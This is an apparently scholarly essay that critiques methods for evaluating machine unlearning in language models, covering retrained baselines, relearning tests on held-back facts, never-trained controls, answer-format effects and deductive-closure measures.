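Some sentences are easier to predict than others, whatever a model was trained on. Before treating a high surrogate score as a sign of leftover knowledge, a tester needs to know how a model that was never trained on the novel would score on the same sentences.

Jia and colleagues did not make this comparison. They say that evaluation is trivial when a retrained model exists, but they leave such models out of their experiments because retraining a large language model is too costly. That is true for WMDP-bio, because its material was in the models' original training data. But retraining was feasible for the novel, Book X, because Llama-3 had learned it only in fine-tuning. The book makes up less than 1% of the 81.9 MB of fine-tuning text, so fine-tuning Llama-3 again on the rest would have taken about as much compute as the first run.

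In a constructed example, an unlearned model scores 0.20 on the forget set and 0.50 on the surrogate, where a higher score means the text looks better remembered. If a retrained model also scores 0.20 and 0.50, nothing from the novel remains in the unlearned model, and the surrogate is just easier to predict. If the retrained model scores 0.20 and 0.25, a good deal remains. An auditor who has only the unlearned model's two scores can't tell these cases apart.

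The general formula is a difference between two differences. Let $m_U$ be the unlearned model's average score and $m_R$ the retrained model's, on the surrogate $S$ or the forget set $F$:

$$\Delta = \left[m_U(S) - m_U(F)\right] - \left[m_R(S) - m_R(F)\right].$$

The surrogate test measures only the first bracket. The table adds an invented third case, in which the method pushes the forget-set score too low.

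| Case | Unlearned model: forget set, surrogate | Retrained model: forget set, surrogate | First bracket | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left over | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Much left over | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Forget set pushed too low | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the third case $\Delta$ is positive, although the unlearned model does no better on the surrogate than the retrained one. The method has made the novel's own sentences less probable than they would be under a model that had never read them, which gradient ascent does easily. So $\Delta$ measures how unevenly the method worked. The unlearned model's remaining advantage over the retrained model on the surrogate is $m_U(S) - m_R(S)$, which is 0, 0.25 and 0 in the three cases. An auditor should report both this difference and $\Delta$.

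*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the same kind of calculation, known as difference-in-differences, to estimate how much a model has memorised. It compares the change in a model's performance on text it has trained on with the change on text it hasn't. The estimate is valid only if performance on both sets of text would have changed equally without that training. An auditor who can't retrain the model might use an earlier version, such as Llama-3 before any fine-tuning, instead of a retrained one. They would then have to assume that the rest of the fine-tuning data affected scores on the novel and the surrogate equally, which is doubtful if that data includes fan fiction about the novel.

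### Other reasons for a high surrogate score

Llama-3 could also learn about Book X's characters and setting from the fan fiction in its fine-tuning data. The fan fiction for all 12 novels comes to about 47 MB, more than the novels themselves. A model retrained without Book X would still learn from the fan fiction, so it might well score high on the surrogate too.

A language model also wrote the surrogate sentences, and that alone can raise their scores. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) ran membership tests on GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with public training data, comparing Wikipedia passages from that data with passages from outside it. When people had written the outside passages, Min-K% Prob scored the training passage higher in 65% of pairs. When GPT-Neo had written them by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human passage, the figure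 was 8%, so the test usually rated text the model had never trained on as more familiar than its training data. The effect was weaker with text from other models, where the figure was 17% for Llama 3.1 and 33% for GPT-3.5.

When NPO removed Book X from Llama-3, a random surrogate sentence scored higher on Min-K% than a random sentence from the novel about 94% of the time. The figure for GPT-Neo was nearly the same without any unlearning. This shows that machine authorship can produce a difference of this size, although the models and texts differ, so the cause may not be the same in both cases.

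In Naseh and Mireshghallah's study, the zlib ratio, unlike the other metrics, scored GPT-Neo's own text as less familiar than real training text in 69% of pairs. It was also the exception in the surrogate experiment, accounting for nearly all the reversed differences. On the novel, however, it mostly agreed with the other metrics, so machine authorship is a less convincing explanation for those results.

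The fluency check may add to the difference, because it drops candidates that are less probable under the original model than three quarters of the forget set. If the candidates' likelihood scores had exactly the same bell-shaped distribution as the novel's, dropping the lowest quarter would raise their average by 0.42 standard deviations and produce a standardized difference of about 0.48. This difference would exist before any unlearning, and it is just below the 0.5 cut-off for an inconsistency.

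Neither of these effects alone explains differences of around 2, or why the differences grow with distance from the novel. At the lowest distance threshold, the surrogate sentences were also machine-written and had passed the same fluency check, yet the differences were generally below 1. The larger differences might come from knowledge that survived unlearning, or sentences far from the novel might be more ordinary and so easier for any model to predict. The retrained model's scores would help to decide between these explanations.

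### When retraining leaves the information behind

Even a retrained model may still contain what the requester wants removed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They built three training sets of 500 images, one from each of three standard collections of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Each set included three target images and five altered copies of each target. To make a copy of a digit, the researchers divided the image into blocks of two by two pixels and blacked out a random 30% of the blocks.

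They then retrained the model from scratch without a target image and used a reconstruction attack, which recovers training images from a model's parameters. The recovered image no longer resembled the target when the training data contained no altered copies of it, but still looked very much like the target when the copies were present.

This isn't surprising, because the five copies together contain nearly all of the target. Each block has a $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, chance of being black in all five, so on average they lack less than one of a digit's 196 blocks. When the researchers removed all five copies along with the target, the recovered image differed clearly from the target. On the clothing images, removing the copies as well lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with removing the target alone.

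Xu and colleagues regard the first result as a failure of retraining. They define a sample's influence as *mutual information*, roughly how much information the model contains about the sample. By that definition, an image can influence a model that never trained on it, as long as the model trained on something similar.

This is the wrong standard for a data-level request. The retrained model was trained without the target, and what it reveals about the target comes from five other images that nobody asked to remove, so retraining has succeeded. The same model fails a knowledge-level request, in which the requester wants nobody to be able to recover the picture. The remedy is to find the copies and add them to the forget set.

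Something similar happens with text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a model that could recite certain passages. After the researchers removed those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, the new model still completed about 40% of them word for word. When they also removed approximate matches, it completed only about 1%, which suggests that most of the 40% depended on near-copies elsewhere in the data.

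In the Book X experiment, a retrained model can therefore score high on the surrogate for two reasons. The surrogate may be easy for any model to predict, in which case nothing has gone wrong. Or the model may know the story from fan fiction, in which case unlearning has met a data-level request but not a knowledge-level one. To find out which, the researchers could fine-tune another copy of Llama-3 on only the 11 other novels, with no fan fiction about Book X. If that copy also scores 0.50 on the surrogate, the sentences are easy to predict. If it scores 0.25, the fan fiction probably accounts for the difference.

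Xu and colleagues included a baseline of this sort in their work on language models. They fine-tuned several small models on questions and answers about harmful acts, unlearned individual examples and then asked reworded versions of the same questions. In one variant, where the reworded versions were not in the training data, the answers after unlearning still overlapped with the reference answers more than they had before fine-tuning, though less than just before unlearning. The paper's summary that unlearning does not affect the reworded questions is too strong, because the overlap fell. Some of the remaining overlap may also reflect a style of answering rather than knowledge. Still, the comparison with the model before fine-tuning makes this result better evidence than a raw difference in scores that knowledge can survive in text outside the forget set.

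### Whether the method or the metric is at fault

Suppose a retrained model had shown that much of the novel's content remained. The low score for the novel and the high score for the surrogate could still both be accurate, because NPO may have removed the listed text and left the derived knowledge alone. The test even depends on the surrogate score being accurate, because the auditor detects the leftover knowledge with the same metric that is supposed to be unreliable.

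There is independent evidence that unlearning methods leave related knowledge behind. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues tested 15 methods on three datasets. They went beyond the target examples by rewording questions, replacing the subject, reversing the relation or adding one step of reasoning. The unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers.

Jia and colleagues accept that the method may be the cause, but argue that this doesn't justify the metric. They say that when the request concerns copyright or safety, a metric should report the worst result across the forget set and related data. A developer who scores only the forget set may claim that unlearning worked when it didn't.

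This is a good reply if "metric" means the whole procedure, including the choice of text to score. But it doesn't show a flaw in the formulas for likelihood or Min-K%, so a developer who accepts it could keep both and apply them to more text.

The reply doesn't deal with the missing comparison, though. In the constructed example where nothing is left over, the worst score is 0.50, but the retrained model's worst score is also 0.50. A rule based on raw scores would fail a model that had never read the novel. A fairer rule for text $x$ drawn from the forget set and related data would be

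$$\max_x \left[m_U(x) - m_R(x)\right],$$

which is zero in that example and 0.25 in the one where much is left over. For a knowledge-level request, $m_R$ should come from a model that has had no other source for the same knowledge.

A worst-case rule also needs a limit on what counts as related, and it isn't clear where to set one. Jia and colleagues ask whether every forget set has derived text that a given metric scores as remembered. If so, no metric could certify that unlearning had worked. They accept that it may be impossible to evaluate knowledge-level unlearning faithfully, in which case unlearning might be the wrong tool for copyright and safety.

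They also stress that the test can only refute a metric, since a small difference between the two scores doesn't show that the metric is sound. This answers the objection that a hundred sentences can't represent everything a model might derive from a novel, because one good counterexample is enough to refute a metric.

But a sentence is a real counterexample only if it contains knowledge that the requester wants removed and the unlearned model scores it as more familiar than a model without that knowledge would. Jia and colleagues have not shown this for the surrogate sentences. Their results give good reason to distrust a low forget-set score as proof that a novel's content is gone, but they don't measure how much remains.

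For future tests, they recommend sets of examples that all entail the same piece of knowledge, which could avoid several of the problems above. For example, a tester could write several sentences stating which character in Book X betrays the king, and match each with versions that name other characters. Every version would have the same style and author, so neither could explain a preference for the true name. A model never exposed to the story would have little basis for preferring that name.

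## Facts held back from the removal procedure

A model can hardly give an obscure person's birth year unless the year was in its training data, whereas a sentence derived from a novel can be easy to predict for many reasons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test from facts like birth years. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on most of them, and score it on the rest. The held-back facts are unlearned with the others and left out only of the retraining.

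### Why a returning fact must have been stored

Suppose a model knows the birth years of 100 unrelated people and a developer tries to remove all of them by unlearning. A tester then trains the model on 80 of the birth years and asks about the other 20. Learning that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help anyone work out when Alla Nelles was born, so if the model gets most of the 20 right, it must have kept them in its parameters.

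Retraining can bring out the held-back facts because unlearning may leave a fact in the model and only stop the model from giving it. The same change then probably blocks all 100 answers, and undoing it for 80 of them tends to undo it for the other 20. Roger explains in his essay on the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, but its accuracy on the held-back facts should stay low if the facts are gone.

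Deeb and Roger argue that older relearning tests have no reliable baseline. These tests retrain the model on part of the forget set, so a quick recovery may only mean that the model is learning the material afresh. If the facts are independent of one another, a tester can retrain the model on hundreds of them without revealing the answers used for scoring.

They define removal through mutual information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the parameters after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

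$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

One example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. If it had been 1949, the original model would have learned that date instead, but the unlearned model's parameters should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers only questions that nobody could answer by guessing from general knowledge.

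A high score on the held-back facts shows that the information is still in the model. A low score is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Undoing the change for some facts would then not restore the others. The test also requires facts that don't follow from each other, which rules out skills such as programming.

### Datasets and methods

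Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Part of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning before the test |

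WMDP needed the most work because many of its questions test a skill or rely on the same fact as another question, and some are near copies. The researchers removed every question they suspected of these problems, which cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785. For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 questions and scored it on another 157. They did this twice with different held-back questions and averaged the results.

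Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, which GPT-4o wrote from the questions, while retraining and scoring used multiple choice. Most of the experiments were on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three unlearning methods. These were RMU, *gradient difference*, and training the model on wrong answers stated as facts. Gradient difference runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The main results include only unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had dropped by at most 5% of its original value.

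### How much came back

Their measure is the *recovery rate*,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{r_U}{r_O},$$

where $r_U$ is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining and $r_O$ is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three datasets that the model knew from its original training, the rate was above 88% with every method. The paper's abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, which is slightly different, since the original model had also gone through the retraining.

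Guessing alone scores 25%, so the recovery rate can't fall to zero. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves the unlearned model with about 80% of the original's above-chance accuracy, which is still most of the knowledge. However, the method that trains on wrong answers has a high recovery rate partly because it lowered accuracy less than the other methods to begin with.

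Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On Years, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the model still recovered the dates after retraining. They also retrained a Zephyr model that RMU's developers had published, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost.

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the model its facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, so they leave the question open.

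In an earlier version of this experiment, retraining did bring the information back. That version included a few names that appeared more than once with different birth years. A reviewer's question led the researchers to these duplicates, and once they had replaced them, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays after those two methods. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates changed the result, since a duplicate with a different year doesn't give away the right answer.

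### When the test supplies the knowledge

The argument assumes that retraining on some questions teaches the model nothing that helps with the others. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption can be false even when the questions are about different people.

Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU, so it could not have learned anything about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions they had held back. Its accuracy rose significantly. The paper plots the accuracies without giving exact figures, but the axis is marked from 47.5% to 60%, so the gain was probably no more than about 13 points.

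If a tester had found this gain in a model that had unlearned TOFU, it would have looked like leftover knowledge. This would have been a false failure, because the test itself would have produced the gain.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU but don't identify them. They could come from patterns in how GPT-4 invented the authors or from how the wrong options were written. For instance, if right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, a model could learn to pick the longest option. Some of the gain may also have come from Phi-1.5 getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

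How the researchers divided the questions also matters, but the paper doesn't describe it. They say that each question concerns a different person, but there are ten questions per author, so the two sets cover different people only if the researchers kept each author's questions together. If questions about one author were in both sets, the model could have learned real clues, such as the author's home country, and the gain would be weaker evidence about tests that use unrelated facts.

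The paper proposes a principle of *minimal information injection*, under which an evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model it examines. Testers would disclose how much information their procedure could have added and keep that amount within a fixed limit. Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to attacks that search automatically for a prompt, because the prompt may itself contain information about the answers.

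A result can be convincing when the model is trained on very little text. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught the model that much biology. But it is hard to set a general limit on the training text, because nobody can measure exactly how much a model learns from a given text, and Feng and colleagues call their own estimates heuristic.

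### The never-trained control

A tester can instead measure how much the retraining itself adds by applying the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. If that model improves as much as the unlearned one, the improvement isn't evidence of leftover knowledge.

Let $r_N$ be the never-trained model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining. The share of the knowledge that has come back is then roughly

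$$\frac{r_U - r_N}{r_O - r_N}.$$

In an invented example, the original model's accuracy is 65%, unlearning lowers it to 30%, and retraining raises it to 45%. If a never-trained model also goes from 30% to 45%, the share is zero and the method has passed. If the never-trained model stays at 30%, the share is 15/35, or 43%.

Comparing the two models' gains leads to the same conclusion as comparing their accuracies after retraining when both start from the same accuracy, as they do here. But unlearned models often start lower and can gain points just by picking an option more often, as in Doshi and Stickland's Farsi test. Comparing accuracies after retraining avoids this problem.

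*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used this control on the same benchmark and base model as Feng and colleagues, but with open questions about the titles of books by TOFU's invented authors. The retraining text didn't contain these titles. A Phi-1.5 model that had learned TOFU and then unlearned some of the authors by gradient ascent gave between 20% and 40% of the titles, depending on how long the retraining lasted. Phi-1.5 models that had seen only the retraining text gave none. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so there may have been few questions. Still, the regularities that help a model choose among options don't seem to help it name a book, and a model that names one has almost certainly seen the title before.

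The control also works for image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied a wide variety of unlearning methods to make classifiers forget individual images, then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning clearly revealed something that the unlearned models still had.

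### Whether Deeb and Roger already answer the objection

Deeb and Roger write that training on the retraining facts should not raise accuracy on the held-back facts in a model that never learned either set. Their choice of independent facts partly meets this requirement, because one fact doesn't reveal another. But it doesn't rule out regularities in how the questions are written, which Feng and colleagues found.

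For the birthdays, they also ran the control, retraining a model that had never seen the dataset. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, or 49 of 157 questions, when guessing would give about 39. Because this was the best result they obtained, luck could account for much of the difference. Retraining therefore taught this model little or nothing about the held-back birthdays.

This changes how to read the recovery rates on birthdays. The rates below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers mean accuracies below about 34%, if the original model scores about 98%, as a model Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on the dataset did in a related experiment. The never-trained model got 31.2%, so by the formula above, less than about 5% of the knowledge came back. Those two methods therefore did about as well as the test can show. Retraining can't explain RMU's high rate on the same questions, and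 that rate is the paper's clearest evidence that a method hid facts without removing them.

A related experiment confirms that the test can detect hidden birthdays. The researchers taught a model the dataset by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned it by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The model also had to retain other people's birthdays during unlearning, so it couldn't pass by refusing all questions about birth years.

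The three datasets with recovery rates above 88% have no such control. One would be difficult to provide, since a language model trained without any text about the 20th century would be a poor comparison in other ways. The figure of 31.2% doesn't apply to these datasets because different people and programs wrote their questions. For example, one question in Years gives 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options for the accession of King Juan Carlos I of Spain. If the wrong dates usually lie on both sides of the right one, a model could learn to avoid the earliest and latest options without any knowledge of history. A tester could check for this by writing questions in the same way about events that happened after the model's training ended.

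This effect would have to be very large to explain the whole recovery. In the earlier example, the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57%, so retraining would have to raise a model that lacked the facts from 25% to 57%. If retraining raised it to 38%, about the gain that Feng and colleagues found, the share of knowledge recovered would fall from 80% to 71%. The objection therefore makes the size of the recovery uncertain but casts little doubt on the conclusion that the models kept most of the facts.

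*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) provides indirect evidence on this point. It retrained unlearned versions of four models with the same budget. The versions that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, while Zephyr models unlearned with RMU gained 27.8 points from near chance. If the retraining had taught the models how to spot right answers, the barely changed versions should also have improved on the questions they had been getting wrong. This comparison is less direct than a never-trained control, since a model that already answers many questions correctly has less room to improve, but it doesn't require building a model without the knowledge.

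### Multiple choice and other ways of answering

Deeb and Roger score the retrained models only on multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues show that conclusions about unlearning can depend on the question format, and even on how the tester extracts the model's answer.

Multiple-choice tests usually count whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Another method is to show the model the question alone and compare the average log-probability per token of the four answers' text. The researchers unlearned WMDP's biology material with RMU and NPO, then fine-tuned the models on a few examples. Accuracy tended to return to its level before unlearning when they compared letters, but not when they compared the text of the answers, particularly for NPO.

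So a recovery rate of 88% on multiple-choice letters doesn't show that a model can again state the facts in its own words. A low score on text doesn't show that the facts are gone either, because practice with multiple-choice questions may not carry over to other tasks. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning restored accuracy with fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. But one model had unlearned multiple-choice questions with NPO and the other had unlearned research papers with RMU, so some of the difference may come from the method.

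Feng and colleagues also used a memorization detector, which looks for a very short addition to a question that makes the model answer correctly. The table gives the share of 100 biology questions for which it found one.

| How the model has to answer | Original model | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right letter more likely than the other three | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| Right letter more likely than any other token | 90% | 42% | 47% |
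| Right answer written out | 31% | 25% | 43% |

On the top row, unlearning seems to have done little. On the middle row, both methods look effective, and on the bottom row, NPO appears to have made the knowledge easier to extract. The last difference is 12 questions out of 100, so it may be due to chance. The top row may be a poor measure of knowledge, because a short addition can probably push a model towards any of the four letters, right or wrong.

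The same experiment included WMDP's chemistry questions, though neither method was used to remove chemistry knowledge. On the measure in the middle row, RMU left the chemistry score almost unchanged, at 92% compared with 90% for the original model. NPO cut it to 47%, exactly as far as it cut the biology score. NPO's apparent success on biology was therefore mostly a general loss of the model's ability to answer with a letter.

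The paper's other principle, *downstream task awareness*, adds to Thaker and colleagues' call for several question formats. The formats should match how people will use the model, including open questions, and testers should report leakage separately for each format. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments behind this advice covered few methods and only academic benchmarks.

### Results for newer methods

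Researchers have since used Deeb and Roger's datasets to develop unlearning methods that resist retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 80% of the facts for retraining and holding back the other 20%. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, then after retraining.

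| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0%, then 50.5% | 27.9%, then 47.6% | 30.7%, then 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7%, then 43.3% | 32.2%, then 39.5% | 31.7%, then 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
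| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

MLP Breaking resembles RMU but changes the output of the parts of the network thought to store facts. CIR and MCU can be added to either method. Both additions rely on the observation that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions, and that retraining easily reverses the change. CIR filters the shared directions out of each training step. MCU removes them from the activations before computing the loss, so unlearning has to change the activations along the remaining directions.

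After unlearning alone, all six methods score similarly, mostly between 20% and 33%, but they differ after retraining. On cybersecurity, RMU regained about 90% of the original model's accuracy above chance, while MLP Breaking with both CIR and MCU regained 20%. Most of the improvement in MLP Breaking came from CIR, and a smaller part from MCU. MCU without CIR barely helped on cybersecurity, where RMU with MCU still scored 53.9% after retraining. MLP Breaking with both additions also preserved general knowledge much better than plain RMU. After unlearning cybersecurity, it scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 52.8% for RMU and 65.1% for the original model.

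The lowest scores after retraining, between 26% and 32%, are close to the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger's model scored on birthdays it had never been trained on. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but at this level the test can no longer distinguish these models from models that never learned the facts.

Xiao and colleagues report both the score after retraining and its rise over the score after unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which uses all four of Deeb and Roger's datasets, also defines recovery as this rise. A small rise can mean that the facts are gone, but a method that did nothing would also produce one, as happened with the barely changed models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. The score after retraining can reveal this problem. Three of the Llama-3.1-8B models in the same paper had small rises for a different reason: they had collapsed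 during unlearning, and none regained more than 1.2 points. A test of general knowledge can detect this kind of damage.

The choice of facts to hold back can also matter. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided WMDP into two parts, A and B, and tested a variant of RMU. Retraining on multiple-choice questions from A gave a recovery rate of 0.95 on B, while retraining on questions from B gave only 0.26 on A. When the retraining used ordinary text instead, the rates were 1.35 and 0.66. If 1 means full recovery, a rate of 1.35 means that the model scored higher on B than it had before unlearning, which would suggest that the text taught it some of the answers.

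For MCU, a low score is open to another reading. In a simplified mathematical model of retraining, Xiao and colleagues find that the share of a change which retraining undoes along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. MCU deliberately moves the change into such directions, so part of its success may come from making the facts slow to return, even though they are still stored. Xiao and colleagues offer a further argument that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably restore these directions, because the training signals from different examples cancel out. That would protect the facts from this kind of retraining, but it doesn't establish that the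 parameters no longer contain them.

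## Facts that can be deduced from other facts

Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't follow from one another, so that retraining on some wouldn't reveal the rest. But much of what a model has learned can be deduced from other facts it has learned. Suppose a forget set lists only the fact that A is C's grandparent, and the model has also learned that A is B's parent and B is C's parent. An unlearning method can stop the model from answering a question about the listed fact without removing the other two. Anyone who extracts those two from the model can then deduce that A is C's grandparent.

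### Blocking every route to a fact

The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is the set plus everything that can be derived from it by repeatedly applying given rules. One rule here is that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The closure of the two parent facts therefore contains the grandparent fact, so deleting only the grandparent fact leaves the closure unchanged.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $R$ the rules, $U$ the facts the model has lost and $\Omega$ the closure. The method has *deeply unlearned* a fact $k$ if

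$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R).$$

There is usually more than one way to get there. Suppose the model knows five facts:

1. A is C's grandparent (the listed fact).
2. A is B's parent.
3. B is C's parent.
4. D is B's sibling.
5. A is D's parent.

Under a second rule, a parent of someone is also a parent of that person's siblings. Removing facts 1 and 2 is no longer enough, because fact 2 can be deduced from facts 4 and 5, and fact 1 can then be deduced from facts 2 and 3. Three sets of removals work: {1, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. Each is *minimal*, meaning that putting back any one of its facts makes fact 1 deducible again.

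Wu and colleagues measure *recall*, the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set $U^*$ gives the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of all the facts outside that set that the model still knows:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}.$$

A method that removes facts 1 and 2 has an accuracy of 1 and a recall of 2/3, because it removes two of the three facts in {1, 2, 4}. It would appear completely successful if only the listed fact were scored.

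The recall of 2/3 slightly overstates how well unlearning worked. Any set of removals that blocks the deduction contains a minimal set, so the fact is safe only when recall is exactly 1. At 2/3, the deduction works as well as it did before unlearning. Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method has removed, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that the fact stays hidden.

### One hundred invented relatives

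These measures require a tester to know every relevant fact and rule. Wu and colleagues found real knowledge bases too incomplete for this. Some, for instance, recorded that one country borders another but not the reverse. So they invented a family network of 100 people over four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships and fine-tuned four language models on the facts until the models memorised them.

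Finding the best minimal set exactly is too slow in general, so the researchers use a random search. Their program deletes one fact from each combination of facts that implies the target, and does the same for every fact it has deleted. It then restores any fact that didn't need to be deleted. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Some sets had more than ten members. If the search misses the set that fits best, the reported recall is too low.

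Each run of the test has to remove only one fact, and the researchers averaged the results over 55 facts, five for each type of relationship. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tried *task vectors*, a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit the target fact and then moves the original's parameters in the opposite direction. The fourth method, from *Who's Harry Potter*, also trains an overfitted copy, but uses it only to lower the probabilities of the tokens that the copy makes more likely.

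Gradient ascent removed the listed fact with little loss of accuracy, so it succeeded by the usual score. The next table shows the accuracy that remained when a method was applied strongly enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
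| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best figure, 0.77, means the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept, or roughly 160 of the 700 in the dataset, in order to remove one. Even then, a recall of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the removed fact can no longer be deduced. When the researchers instead held accuracy at 0.8 or more, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3, while NPO reached 0.70 and 0.44.

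The accuracy figure also understates how many true facts are lost, because it excludes the minimal set. A perfect method that deleted ten true facts about a family to hide an eleventh would still score 1.

After gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on birth years, birthplaces and jobs but was only about 0.6 on family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how close those facts are to the target. The reason may be simpler. Every question about a relationship has a one-word answer such as "father" or "child", so making "child" a less likely answer to one question could easily make it less likely for others. Some of the recall may therefore come from supporting facts that disappeared because their answers used the same word.

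The researchers also suggest that larger models do better because they capture the connections between facts. The table fits that idea for three of the methods, but not for task vectors. With accuracy held at 0.8, task vectors reached a recall of 0.61 on GPT2-XL and only 0.58 and 0.48 on the Llama models.

None of the four methods trained on a retain set, though doing so might have preserved many of the 160 facts. The methods also weren't given the rules or a list of the supporting facts, so they could affect those facts only as a side effect of unlearning the target. A method that identified which supporting facts to remove might lose far fewer others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes this approach, working backwards from the target fact to find which premises to remove.

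### Scoring a graph of related facts

Most real-world facts don't follow from others by strict rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive. Unlearning may remove the fact that someone runs a company but leave the facts that this person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. None of these proves that the person runs the company, but together they make it likely.

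Their test uses YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each of 200 target facts, they look for chains of up to three facts that lead from the subject of the target to its object. They ask the unlearned model whether each candidate fact is true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and measure its uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities,

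$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fact is added to the graph if the model chooses "Yes" and $H$ is at most 1. If "Yes" has 90% and the other two answers have 5% each, $H$ is about 0.57, so the fact is added. If the split is 60%, 20% and 20%, $H$ is about 1.37, which is too high.

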